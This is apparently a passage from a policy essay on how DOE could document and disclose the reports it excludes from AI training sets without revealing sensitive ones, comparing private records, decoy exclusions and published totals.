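The Federal Geographic Data Committee recommends recording that a review took place, what the reviewers decided and when, and which safeguards they applied. The record should also give the concern and the legal authority for any restriction, so that a later reviewer can understand the decision and change it if the risk has changed. For a training set, the record should also identify the exact versions of the collection, the question set and the model, because approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. It should include a date to revisit the decision, well before the five years the committee allowed for reviewing its own guidelines.

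The Department of Energy plans a secure, searchable catalog of Genesis models, with cards that describe each model and its data. These cards could also list the dates, versions and offices responsible. The reasons for an exclusion should go in a separate record with tighter access, because a useful explanation might state the conclusion that worried the reviewers.

A public list of the excluded reports would show outsiders where to look, just as a list of withdrawn reports would. If DOE excluded 200 of the 100,000 reports in a collection, outsiders would have to search only those 200.

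Even if the developer keeps the list private, publishing a complete inventory of its training data would reveal it, because anyone could compare the inventory with OSTI's catalog and see what was missing. Publishing digital fingerprints of the files instead of their titles would not help, because anyone can download the public reports and compute the same fingerprints. Keeping the inventory private conflicts with Hugging Face's call for developers to disclose their training data, which is otherwise a good idea.

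DOE could hide the sensitive reports by also leaving out 1,800 harmless ones chosen at random, so that only one in ten of the missing reports would be sensitive. The model would lose nearly 2% of the collection, which would matter little as long as the harmless reports don't all come from one small field. But this would only make a search for the sensitive reports take longer, and DOE's records would be misleading unless the protected version showed which exclusions were random.

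Publishing totals would be simpler. DOE could announce that it had left out 200 reports, break that number down by broad subject and general reason, and give the full list to its inspector general or another auditor with the right clearances. The subjects would have to be broad, because "three reports on one type of pump" would reveal almost as much as the titles. Outside scientists would have to trust the auditor, but they could at least see whether DOE had left out 200 reports or 20,000, and object if the number kept growing.
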